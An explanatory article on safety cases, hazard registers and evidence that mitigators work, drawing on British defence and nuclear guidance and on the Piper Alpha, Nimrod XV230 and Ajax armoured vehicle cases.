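# Hazard registers and proof that mitigators work in safety cases, from defence and industry to frontier AI

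## What a safety case is and what it must contain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be an aircraft, an oil platform, a nuclear reactor or a warship, and it includes people and procedures as well as machinery. The burden of proof is on whoever builds or runs the system. The practice developed in British high-hazard industry and defence, and companies that train the most capable AI models have recently begun to use it.

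British defence takes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-056. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure better known as SMP12, repeats the requirement that the argument be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and concern "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for using a patrol boat in harbour therefore does not cover using it in the open sea.

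*JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's current policy on safety cases, allows an ordinary risk assessment for simple, routine work. It requires a safety case only when a system is so complex, novel or large that a single assessment cannot show that its risks are adequately controlled. The length of a safety case varies accordingly, from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the very large submissions that support a nuclear licence.

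The safety case report is one of three documents that belong to the safety case and are often confused with it. The report summarises the case at one moment, and a project writes it for milestones such as user trials, the start of production or entry into service. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and its parts may be kept in many different places. Under SMP12, officials review and sign the report, but nobody can approve or endorse the whole case. If the report omits a hazard that is in the case, the decision therefore doesn't take that hazard into account.

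The hazard register is the live record of known hazards, their mitigators (measures meant to remove or reduce each hazard) and the remaining risk. The Ministry of Defence calls it a key part of the safety case and puts its sheets in the report's appendices. The safety case must also contain a separate argument that these entries show the system is acceptably safe.

A certificate of compliance records that a product met a rule or standard. It goes into the safety case as evidence, but under SMP12 a project that complies with a regulatory regime does not hand its responsibility to the regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, warns in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), written for its inspectors, that an organisation can follow a set standard strictly without ever considering whether doing so reduces the risk enough.

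### Where the practice came from

Safety cases became a legal requirement in the British North Sea because of the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the platform, which Occidental Petroleum operated (Vielvoye 1990). The disaster killed 167 people; 61 survived, some by jumping 175 feet from the helicopter deck (Offshore Technology, *Piper Alpha Disaster*). The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. He found that the first leak was of condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, and traced it to simultaneous maintenance on a pump and related safety equipment.

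Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The government accepted all of them, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*, a conference paper from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and AEA Technology. HSE became the single regulator for offshore safety. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put some of the principal recommendations into law, as HSE (1995) noted in an early evaluation. The idea of a safety case was older. The 1984 regulations for major accident hazards onshore, which Cullen's report examined, already required something similar from operators.

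In his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen said that a safety case regime should "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks". ONR still quotes this remark in *Safety cases*, its current guide for nuclear inspectors, which replaced the 2022 guide in June 2026 without fundamentally changing the standards.

### What the guidance calls for

Safety case guidance varies in how binding it is. The Ministry of Defence's safety policy uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for good practice, and it uses "should" for most of the contents it lists for a safety case. ONR prescribes no format, but its guides are backed by a licence condition that requires every nuclear licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

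The table sorts the main items by purpose. Some help to build an integrated hazard summary, which is a single account of all the hazards, their interactions and the total remaining risk. Others are evidence about mitigators. The rows on equipment come from the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026).

| Item | Guidance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the hazards and likely accidents, with the main areas of risk | Ministry of Defence, SMP12 | Hazard summary |
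| The residual risk that the system poses | Ministry of Defence, SMP12 | Hazard summary |
| Issues at the interfaces between systems | Ministry of Defence, SMP12 | Hazard summary |
| Cumulative and interrelated risks in one coherent body of evidence | Ministry of Defence, Element 4 | Hazard summary |
| A top report on main hazards, safety functions, mitigators and residual risk | ONR, 2026 guide | Both |
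| A fault schedule: each fault, its frequency, its consequences without protection, and the mitigators against it | ONR, 2022 guide | Both |
| Safety requirements that match the equipment as designed and implemented | Ministry of Defence, Element 7 | Mitigator in place |
| Proof that users received and implemented the protective devices, instructions and training | Ministry of Defence, Element 7 | Mitigator in place |
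| Operating limits, maintenance and tests, in a form that lets inspectors track them onto the plant | ONR, 2022 guide | Mitigator in place |
| Experiment or analysis that validates assumptions about performance | ONR, 2022 guide | Mitigator works |

None of these documents uses the phrase "integrated hazard summary". Element 4 comes closest because it requires a holistic view of cumulative and interrelated risks, which the policy gives as a feature that separates a safety case from routine risk assessment. The report template in SMP12 is weaker here because it lists hazards, residual risk and interfaces separately, so a project could fill in every entry without explaining how one hazard makes another worse. SMP12 does cover combined effects elsewhere. When a project wants to pass a milestone with missing information and temporary limits on use, the responsible official should consider whether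 several such limits might interact in a way that degrades safety.

ONR expects a safety case to have nine qualities. One is "integrated", which means that the case covers the facility's dependence on other facilities and on services such as power and water, and the links to the cases for security or the environment. Hazards that combine or trigger one another come under a different quality, "complete", where inspectors learn to look for flawed fault analysis, including too little thought about such hazards. Where a site holds several facilities with separate safety cases, ONR also expects a demonstration of safety for the site as a whole.

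The guidance is more concrete about whether mitigators are present than about how well they work. Under Element 7, those who supply the equipment should be able to show that the safety requirements match it as built, and those who receive it should be able to show that they received the protective devices, information and training and put them into use. The policy also warns that mitigators are unlikely to be effective if people cannot easily put them into practice. ONR's symptoms of a poor safety case include key safety measures that nobody has implemented and that plant operations do not reflect.

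Performance gets less direct treatment, at least in defence. SMP12 sets nine minimum items of evidence, but none explicitly covers whether each mitigator works. The closest is the first, which is evidence that the system has met all its safety requirements or that there is adequate mitigation for the failures. This would reveal a weak mitigator only if a requirement set a level of performance for it. Nuclear practice goes further, because a new plant has a commissioning stage. Before a facility operates, ONR expects its owner to demonstrate that all systems important to safety function safely, and to have completed and validated every necessary action. Under the 2022 guide, the commissioning programme should also confirm, as far as practicable, that safety procedures are effective.

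Both regulators expect safety cases to be kept up to date. The Ministry of Defence wants an equipment safety case reviewed at least every two years, and updated whenever the equipment or its use changes materially. For a nuclear site, ONR expects full periodic reviews at most ten years apart unless there is a robust justification for a longer gap, with routine changes to the case in between.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

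Most modern safety cases link three kinds of statement. A claim is an assertion that people can check, such as that a reactor's fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal operation. Evidence is the body of facts offered in support: test results, calculations, operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, together with its assumptions. Take an invented example, a factory press with a light beam across its opening:

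- Claim: the press cannot close on the operator's hand.
- Argument: a hand that breaks the beam needs at least 0.2 seconds to reach the danger point, and the press stops sooner than that.
- Evidence: in 200 tests across all working speeds, the slowest stop took 0.12 seconds; an inspection of this press found the beam fitted and switched on.
- Assumption: nobody can reach around the beam.

Each line can fail by itself. Without the inspection, the 200 tests might have been done on a different press, and the inspection alone shows only that a beam is there. If a tall operator can reach over the top, the claim is false even though both pieces of evidence are still true.

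A real safety case has hundreds of such chains, in which a broad claim is split into narrower ones until evidence can settle each one. ONR holds that evidence has no value unless it links to a claim, and that inspectors should ask whether each piece matches the real situation. The Ministry of Defence ranks deductive arguments, whose conclusions are already implicit in the evidence, above inductive arguments, which extrapolate from evidence such as the press tests. It ranks arguments from expert judgement or custom last. In general, the Ministry gives more credit to evidence about the product than to evidence that its makers followed a good process.

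SMP12 also says that projects should try to refute the arguments and evidence in their safety case throughout the system's life. The safety case report should set out any counter-evidence and what the project did about it. Under SMP12, a safety case may validly conclude that the system is not safe enough.

### Residual risk and who accepts it

Residual risk is the risk that always remains after the assessor has given the mitigators credit. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually describe this as making the risk ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Ministry of Defence considers a risk ALARP when the money, time and effort needed for further mitigators would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The person who controls the activity must demonstrate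 that disproportion.

To show that risks at a nuclear site are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the owner must document the options considered, justify the criteria for choosing among them, and discard an option only if it is less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says it is a common mistake to claim that a design is ALARP because it has met its numerical targets, when a reasonable further improvement may still be available.

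A risk can be ALARP and still be high if no further reduction is practicable, so the Ministry also tests whether the risk is tolerable. Its framework has three regions. Risks in the top region can be justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as combat or saving a life. In the middle region, an activity may go ahead if its benefit warrants the risk and further reduction is impracticable or too costly. In the bottom region, where both the likelihood and the severity of harm are very low, the policy requires no detailed demonstration.

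A named person then accepts the risk, and who that is depends on how large the risk is. Defence organisations place each risk on a grid with five levels of severity, up to multiple fatalities, and five levels of likelihood, from under 5% a year to over 75%. A medium risk goes to a commander, manager or other accountable person. The most senior leader, the duty holder (the person who answers for the risk to life) or a nominated risk owner must formally acknowledge a very high risk, and the activity normally stops. Staff must also refer a risk to someone more senior when they are unsure whether the present mitigators are adequate. For land equipment, SMP12 requires the duty holder and the project's safety lead to sign the safety case jointly, so that the person who answers for the risk has seen the argument for accepting it.

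All of this depends on the signatory receiving an accurate risk figure. Suppose a hazard would cause a fatal accident with a probability of 10% a year, and the safety case credits a mitigator with stopping nine accidents in ten. The stated residual risk is 0.10 × (1 − 0.9), or 1% a year, which falls in the lowest column of the grid. If nobody fitted the mitigator, the true risk is still 10% a year, one column higher, and the signatory has accepted ten times the stated risk.

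Now suppose the mitigator works, but the system has twenty independent hazards of this kind, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident in a year. Every hazard sits in the lowest column, but the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and no single entry shows this combined risk. If the hazards share a cause, or one sets off another, this figure will also be misleading because it assumes they are independent.

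Anyone asked to accept a risk based on a safety case therefore needs to ask whether the case's owner has brought all the hazards together in one account, including the ways they combine, and has shown that each mitigator is in place and works.

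## The hazard register and what counts as a hazard

A register entry should describe a hazard, but people often record something related instead, such as a part that might break or the accident they fear. The wording matters because it affects which mitigators people look for.

Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis*, describe an aircraft on which a joint in a fuel pipe sat close to a valve for hot air from the engine. The case separates into four parts:

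- Causes: the joint can leak, and the valve gets hot enough to ignite fuel.
- Hazard: fuel is touching the hot valve.
- Accident: a fire or explosion in flight.
- Consequence: deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

The hot valve counts as a cause even though it is working normally. Jones and Wilson define a cause as an event or property that must be present for the hazard to exist, and the temperature a part reaches in ordinary use is such a property.

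If the register had listed "fuel joint leaks" as the hazard, the obvious mitigators would have been a better seal and more frequent inspections. With both in place, the entry would have looked finished, even if nobody had asked what happens to fuel that escapes anyway or comes from a different pipe. If the entry had read "fire in flight", the obvious mitigator would have been a fire extinguisher, and one in the engine might have seemed enough for the whole aircraft. When the entry reads "fuel is touching the hot valve", the next question is what keeps the two apart. Nothing did on this aircraft, and Jones and Wilson suggest a shield over the hot surface.

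Official definitions differ on this point. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010) defines a hazard as "any condition, event, or circumstance which could induce an accident", which is broad enough to include the leaking joint. The British defence definition is more specific and calls for naming the functions or components involved and the states they are in.

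### What an entry contains

The Ministry of Defence's procedure for registers, *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), suggests five parts: an introduction that describes the system and the risk scales, a list of accidents, a list of hazards, a short statement of the system's current risk class, and a journal of every change. Accidents and hazards have separate lists because one hazard can lead to several accidents and one accident can follow from several hazards.

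The table shows one completed hazard entry, for the fuel joint and hot valve in an invented fleet of twelve aircraft. SMP11 divides the probability target into a random element, such as wear, and a systematic element, such as a design or software error.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and description | H-014. Fuel is touching the left hot-air valve while the valve is hot enough to ignite it. See drawing FS-220. |
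| Causes | The fuel joint above the valve leaks. The valve runs hot on every flight. |
| Linked accident and severity | A-03, fire in flight. Catastrophic. |
| Probability target | Random: at most 1 in 1,000,000 flying hours. Systematic: no separate target, as no software or electronics is involved. |
| Predicted probability | 1 in 10,000 flying hours without a shield (6 leaks in 60,000 hours); 1 in 1,000,000 with one. |
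| Further action needed? | Yes. |
| Options considered | Move the joint (rejected: the new route needs two extra joints). Put a steel shield over the valve (chosen). |
| Action | Modification M-118 adds the shield. Drawing FS-220 now shows it. |
| Mitigators in place | Joint inspection every 50 flying hours on all 12 aircraft. Shield on 9 aircraft. |
| Mitigators planned | Shield on the other 3 aircraft by 30 June. |
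| Owners | Manufacturer for the shield; maintenance unit for the inspections. |
| Evidence | Photographs of 9 shields. Rig test: 300 simulated leaks, none of which reached the valve. Inspection records. |
| ALARP justification | Provisional until all 12 aircraft have the shield. |
| Full analysis | Report ZA-7, section 4. |
| Status | Open. |

SMP11's list of fields for a hazard doesn't include causes or evidence about mitigators; this example adds both. The "action" field is for a reference to the design documents that changed, so a project could complete it by citing the new drawing. The drawing shows that the design includes a shield, but not whether any aircraft has one. SMP11 partly makes up for this elsewhere by requiring reports from the register to distinguish mitigators already in place from those that are only planned.

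That distinction can change the risk figure. If all twelve aircraft fly equally often, the average probability of the hazard is (9 × 0.000001 + 3 × 0.0001) ÷ 12, or about 1 in 39,000 flying hours. Crediting the shield to the whole fleet would give 1 in 1,000,000, which is too low by a factor of about 26.

The owners in the table are responsible for mitigators. SMP11 doesn't assign any hazard a single owner, because the mitigators for one hazard may belong to a manufacturer, a training authority and the users. Only the official with overall authority for the project is responsible for the whole. This is realistic, but each owner can do their job properly without anyone noticing that a mitigator is missing.

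### Open, managed and closed

Each project defines its own statuses when it sets up its register, but SMP11 recommends that a hazard stay open, and its ALARP argument provisional, until someone confirms that every mitigating action is satisfactorily complete. The Ministry's 2007 version of *SMP11* gives the same advice. Both versions give the example of a mitigator that depends on an operating procedure, which might not be written until long after engineers have identified the hazard.

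Equipment should not go into use, even for trials, until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. In exceptional cases, a military project may make that declaration while mitigators are still outstanding, provided it follows strict guidelines. An entry marked "ALARP" is therefore not proof that the mitigators exist.

"Closed" can also mean either that the hazard no longer exists or that it still exists but the project has finished work on it. SMP11 has no "managed" status, but a project can add one for the second case. Once all twelve aircraft have shields, H-014 would be managed, because the joint can still leak and the valve is still hot, so the shields still need looking after. It would be closed only if engineers removed the hazard, for example by rerouting the pipe away from anything hot.

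A project should have to support each change in a hazard's status with evidence that the new status is correct. To mark H-014 as managed, it should have to show that every aircraft has a shield, that a test supports the claimed reduction in risk, and that routine inspections would catch a shield someone removed and forgot to refit. To close H-014, it should have to show that the pipe follows the new route on the aircraft themselves.

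A list of mitigators isn't enough, as a real case from Jones and Wilson shows. On a large transport aircraft, grease from the nose landing gear could get into a compartment that held liquid oxygen equipment, where an oxygen leak could make the grease catch fire spontaneously. The aircraft had caps to contain the grease, and a notice instructed maintenance staff to keep the area clean, but inspectors still found grease there.

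SMP11 also lets a project close an entry as "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with a justification. These closures deserve particular scrutiny because they remove the need for any mitigator. Manufacturers' failure rates are weak support for closing an entry this way. Jones and Wilson warn that pipe joints and similar parts seldom perform in operation as claimed, and that records do not capture every leak.

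Another weakness is that SMP11 lets the register's administrator close entries without an independent person's agreement. The administrator answers to either the contractor's safety engineer or the Ministry's safety manager. Independent auditors may still inspect the register, and a safety committee reviews outstanding issues.

### How people find hazards

Three widely used methods each start from a different question, and the fuel joint and hot valve show what each is likely to find.

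In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group of experts considers what would happen if part of the system departed from its intended behaviour. They take one section at a time, such as the fuel pipe, state what it should do, and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". "No flow" suggests a starved engine, and "flow other than to the engine" suggests a leak. The group can then find the hazard only if somebody knows what is next to the leak. If the fuel system is on one drawing and the hot-air system on another, the group may study both without learning that they are a few centimetres apart. HAZOP is also weaker where the intended behaviour is itself dangerous, because the group looks for departures from it.

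In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the system. A longer version, FMECA, also ranks how critical each failure is. The method is thorough for single failures. The fuel joint would get a row for leaking, with loss of fuel as the likely effect. The valve would get rows for sticking open and sticking shut, but none for being hot, because being hot is not a failure.

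Jones and Wilson point out that FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that combine failures into the paths leading to an accident) often assume that systems are independent of one another, which can badly distort the numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks that a leak is dangerous only when the valve overheats. If leaks occur in 1 flying hour in 10,000 and overheating in 1 in 100,000, the analyst would multiply the two and predict the hazard once in a billion hours. But if the valve gets hot enough on every flight to make a leak dangerous, the true figure is once in 10,000 hours.

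The most recent of the three is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command, who or what receives it, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these unsafe cases.

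On the example aircraft, one command is to shut off the hot air. Failing to give it is unsafe when there is fuel near the valve, and the crew might well not give it if no sensor alerts them to the leak. STPA can find this missing sensor even if every component works. It can also deal with software and human decisions that FMEA handles poorly. However, its results depend on the control diagram, which shows commands and signals but not where pipes run. STPA also doesn't produce a probability, so the register needs another source for that field.

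Unlike the three methods, zonal hazard analysis is designed to find hazards that come from where things are in the aircraft. Inspectors divide the aircraft into zones and look in each one for systems that could affect each other, including fuel or other fluids that enter from the next zone. They should examine aircraft as the squadrons operate them and talk to the people who fly and maintain them. Jones and Wilson, who worked for the defence technology company QinetiQ and drew on its inspections of more than a dozen aircraft types, write that zonal analysis cannot find every credible risk alone, and they recommend a diverse range of methods.

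### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had flown versions of the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod MR2 numbered XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire began in a bay in the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach. A duct carrying very hot air ran through the bay. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve further forward during refuelling and run back along the aircraft into the bay. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely source. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* concludes from this that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft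 failed. In that case, the valve released fuel and the duct ran hot, both as designed, and a component-by-component search for failures would have had little chance of finding the combination.

The Nimrod had a safety case, produced in three phases between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The project team accepted the supposedly complete work at a PowerPoint session.

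BAE Systems left it far from complete, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures come from the Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. The two groups overlap, so together they cover less than 70% of the hazards. The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was in both. Many open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.

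The register was accurate in this respect, since it recorded H73 as unfinished, but the people responsible for acting on that information didn't do so. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave judged plainly wrong.

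The entries also contained false statements about the aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority lists several that bear directly on the fire:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
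| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational Nimrods had a coupling leak about once a fortnight |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. A leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, that would take 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. Even if the estimate applied separately to each of a hundred couplings on an aircraft, it would take about thirty aircraft flying continuously.

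The Authority adds that the false claim about fire detection and suppression could also have discouraged people from thinking further about the fire hazard, because it appeared to be a strong mitigator. Jones and Wilson conclude that anyone who credits a fire detection or suppression system should cite the maintenance manual or written confirmation from the designer, and that analysts should feel free to challenge the claim. Inspecting the bay would have provided even better evidence.

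The Nimrod safety case entirely omitted one fuel path, from the overflow valve back into the bay. In-service experience had already shown that fuel could escape from this valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back. The aircraft had undergone a zonal analysis, the method best suited to this danger, but the Review found shortfalls in how it was done.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible even though nobody had listed the overflow as a cause. If the project team had treated "fuel is touching the hot duct" as a serious hazard, it could have switched off the duct in flight or insulated it fully. Either step would have protected the aircraft from fuel from any source, including the overflow, which better couplings would not have stopped.

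The Ministry created the Military Aviation Authority as a result of the Review, according to DE&S, its equipment and support organisation. The Authority's manual now covers the Nimrod errors alongside seven "traps" that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described in 2008. One trap, especially relevant to registers, is a safety case that states that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the register for proof, when the entries support that claim less clearly. The Nimrod register could not have supported it, because 40% of hazards were open. Another trap is a safety case that nobody consults once it is finished. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Kelly also warned that organisations often train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them, which fits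 QinetiQ's part in the affair.

These errors rested on a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. Haddon-Cave wanted to change this attitude as well as the procedure. He recommended one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

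### Why a register cannot prove that it is complete

A register covers only the hazards that someone has thought of, even if every entry is accurate and every mitigator is in place. A missing entry may mean that there is no hazard or that nobody has found it, and the register doesn't show which. Kelly's example has the same limit because it refers only to "identified" hazards, so it can be true even if nobody has identified the worst one.

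Past incidents are the most direct outside check on a hazard register. The 2007 version of the Ministry's procedure for finding hazards, *SMP05*, already listed earlier registers and the accident history of similar systems among its inputs. Under SMP11, any relevant incident should prompt an update. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, while the safety case was still unfinished. The Review's executive summary says the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

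Incident records contain little about hazards that have not yet caused an incident, so the search also needs people with different knowledge. A maintainer could have told the Nimrod safety case team how often couplings leaked, and any of the aircrew could have told them that the duct was in use throughout flight.

Comparing the lists of two teams that worked separately can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the hazards, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are probably missing.

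The estimate assumes that the two teams' findings are independent. If both work from the same out-of-date drawings, they will find and miss the same hazards, and their close agreement will make the list look nearly complete. A second team is therefore most useful when it has different sources, such as the aircraft itself and the people who work on it.

The list can also go out of date, because each modification can add hazards that were not there when the teams looked. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that even a simple change of equipment may do so. The Nimrod's design flaws accumulated in this way. The manufacturers fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, extended it for air conditioning in about 1979, and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

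## The integrated hazard summary, tested on the Ajax armoured vehicle

Even a complete and current register describes hazards one at a time, but the people who use a system face many at once. An integrated hazard summary uses the register to work out the total risk to each person, the causes that several hazards share, and the hazards that make others worse. It also covers the boundaries between organisations' work, where each contractor may do its own part properly but assume that someone else is handling the rest.

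### Adding up the risk to one person

A vehicle might have 150 hazards in its register, each of which gives a crew member a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in any year. As a guideline, HSE treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as the most that workers should normally bear. Each hazard carries a hundredth of that risk, so a reviewer who takes the entries one by one will find nothing alarming. Together they come to 150 × 0.00001, or 1.5 in 1,000, which is 50% above the limit. To meet the limit, the average risk per hazard would have to fall to 1 in 150,000, and the duty to make further practicable reductions would still apply.

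The sum is valid only if each figure is the chance of death, not just the chance that the hazard arises, and if one person is exposed to all 150 hazards. If only one occurrence in ten kills, the total is 0.15 in 1,000, well inside the limit. A driver exposed to 90 of the hazards bears a risk of 0.9 in 1,000, while a driver who also helps the mechanics, and so is exposed to 120, bears 1.2 in 1,000. The summary therefore needs a total for each role, because a single total for the vehicle could hide the risk to the person at greatest risk.

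If each figure is right, the chance that at least one hazard kills the crew member cannot be greater than the sum of the figures, whether or not the hazards are independent. If they are independent, the exact chance is 1 − 0.99999¹⁵⁰, which is still 1.5 in 1,000 to two significant figures. If all 150 had a single cause and always occurred together, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

Each figure is hard to get right because analysts often estimate a hazard assuming everything else is normal. Suppose a driver's chance of dying in a rollover is 1 in 100,000 a year when alert, but 1 in 500 when exhausted by vibration. If drivers are exhausted for 5% of their time at the wheel, the true figure is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.002, or about 1 in 9,000. The rollover entry, which assumes an alert driver, is too low by a factor of about eleven, and nobody can correct it without reading the vibration entry.

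A few wrong entries can also account for most of the total. Suppose three of the 150 hazards have low figures only because each is credited with a mitigator that cuts the risk a hundredfold, and none of those mitigators works. The actual risk from each is then 1 in 1,000. Together the three contribute 3 in 1,000, twice as much as the other 147 combined.

Many engineers distrust such totals, with some reason, because the figures for human error and design faults are often little better than guesses. Many registers avoid the problem by sorting hazards into bands, but bands cannot be added up. If twenty independent hazards were all in the Ministry of Defence's lowest band, under 5% a year, the chance that at least one occurs in a year could be anywhere from almost zero to 64%. A rough total with its uncertainty stated is more useful to the person who has to accept the risk than twenty entries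 marked "low".

### What Ajax crews were exposed to

Ajax is a family of six tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army at Merthyr Tydfil in Wales. The Army ordered 589, for reconnaissance, carrying troops, command, recovery and repair. They were originally due to enter service in 2017. The Ministry signed the first contract in 2010 and the manufacturing contract in 2014, before the design was finished. The National Audit Office (2022), which audits government spending, calculated that the overlap between design and manufacture had grown from the 3 years and 4 months expected in 2014 to 7 years and 9 months. General Dynamics was therefore building vehicles while trials were still revealing faults in them.

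The main hazards were noise and vibration. David King, the Ministry of Defence's director of health, safety and environmental protection, led an inquiry into them in the summer of 2021. His report, the *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), traced both to the tracks, suspension and running gear, to the engine and its mounting, and to poor build quality such as loose bolts and bad welds. A register that lists hearing loss, hand injuries and spinal injuries separately tends to lead to ear protection for the first and time limits for the others. Someone who sees that all three share a cause is more likely to start with the running gear.

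Shared causes also affect how many people are harmed at once. If a hundred soldiers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year from unrelated accidents, the Army can expect about one death a century. If the whole risk instead comes from a single event that would kill all hundred, the Army can expect that event about once in 10,000 years. Each soldier's risk is the same in both cases, so a table of individual risks would not show the difference.

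Noise also shows how hazards can worsen one another. The legal limit on a worker's daily exposure is 87 decibels at the ear, and King's team reported maximum levels of around 117 on Ajax vehicles. Decibels are logarithmic, so the extra 30 mean a thousand times the sound energy. At 117 decibels, a crew member without ear protection would reach the limit for an eight-hour day in about 29 seconds.

Almost everything therefore depended on the headset. In October 2019 the trials crews had changed from Bluetooth headsets supplied by General Dynamics to the Army's standard Combat Mk II, which the Ministry does not class as protective equipment. The headset had to block engine noise while delivering speech from the intercom, and the vehicle's communications system made it less effective at blocking noise. As an invented example, if engine noise reaches the ear at 85 decibels and the intercom adds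 another 85, each is below the limit of 87, but the crew member hears 88 because two equal sources together are 3 decibels louder than one.

Responsibility for this hazard was also split between organisations. General Dynamics was contracted to integrate the headset with the vehicle. The government supplied the headset through Defence Digital, the Ministry's information technology branch, while DE&S managed the vehicle contract. King's team found that DE&S and Defence Digital were confused about which of them should check that General Dynamics had done the integration. DE&S had recorded doubts about the headset as early as 2017, but the safety case relied on evidence from General Dynamics based on the assumption that the headset gave enough protection. King concluded that nobody had treated the vehicle, communications and headset as one system from the outset.

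### A calculator in place of measurements

The Ministry issued its first formal safety notice about vibration on Ajax in December 2018, after soldiers had suffered motion sickness in the manufacturer's trials. The notice called for a long-term redesign. In the meantime, crews were to use a General Dynamics calculator that gave the longest safe time in the vehicle for a given speed and terrain. King's team saw no evidence that anyone fitted an engineering solution while soldiers were being exposed.

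The calculator was meant to give each soldier's total exposure to noise and vibration, which is one of the main things an integrated summary should contain. But it used a fairly small set of data, most of it from General Dynamics, and left out some sources that affected the crew.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's scientific agency, advised the project throughout. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) found that Dstl's scientists raised many technical and safety concerns from 2018 to 2020 that DE&S did not resolve to their satisfaction. In January 2020 Dstl warned that the calculator might be underestimating exposure. In September it reported an error in the calculator that meant crews had been exposed to far more noise than anyone had thought.

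The officer commanding the Army's trials unit also objected, writing in February 2020 that the use of "unverified GD data and calculator" was unethical and recommending against starting the trials. The unit later accepted the trials on the condition that any crew member who felt symptoms could stop. This was weak protection for hearing, because damage can occur before a person notices anything wrong.

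Two safety cases let the work continue. General Dynamics and DE&S signed the first in December 2019, with an unusual qualification. They lacked the evidence to show that the vehicle was fully "Safe by Design", but they held that it would be "Safe to Operate" if crews observed certain limitations on its use. DE&S and the Army signed the second in the summer of 2020. It also relied on such limitations, and it allowed an operational regiment to begin training.

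By then soldiers on the trials were reporting to the medical centre. Four went with possible vibration symptoms on 9 July and a fifth the next day, and three more went in August with possible hearing loss. DE&S had the Institute of Naval Medicine measure the vehicles that month because General Dynamics had not fitted instruments to them. The Institute's early results suggested cutting the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but the Ministry did not do this. The Institute's full report in December found that in the worst case a crew member might exceed the legal limit for whole-body vibration in about an hour.

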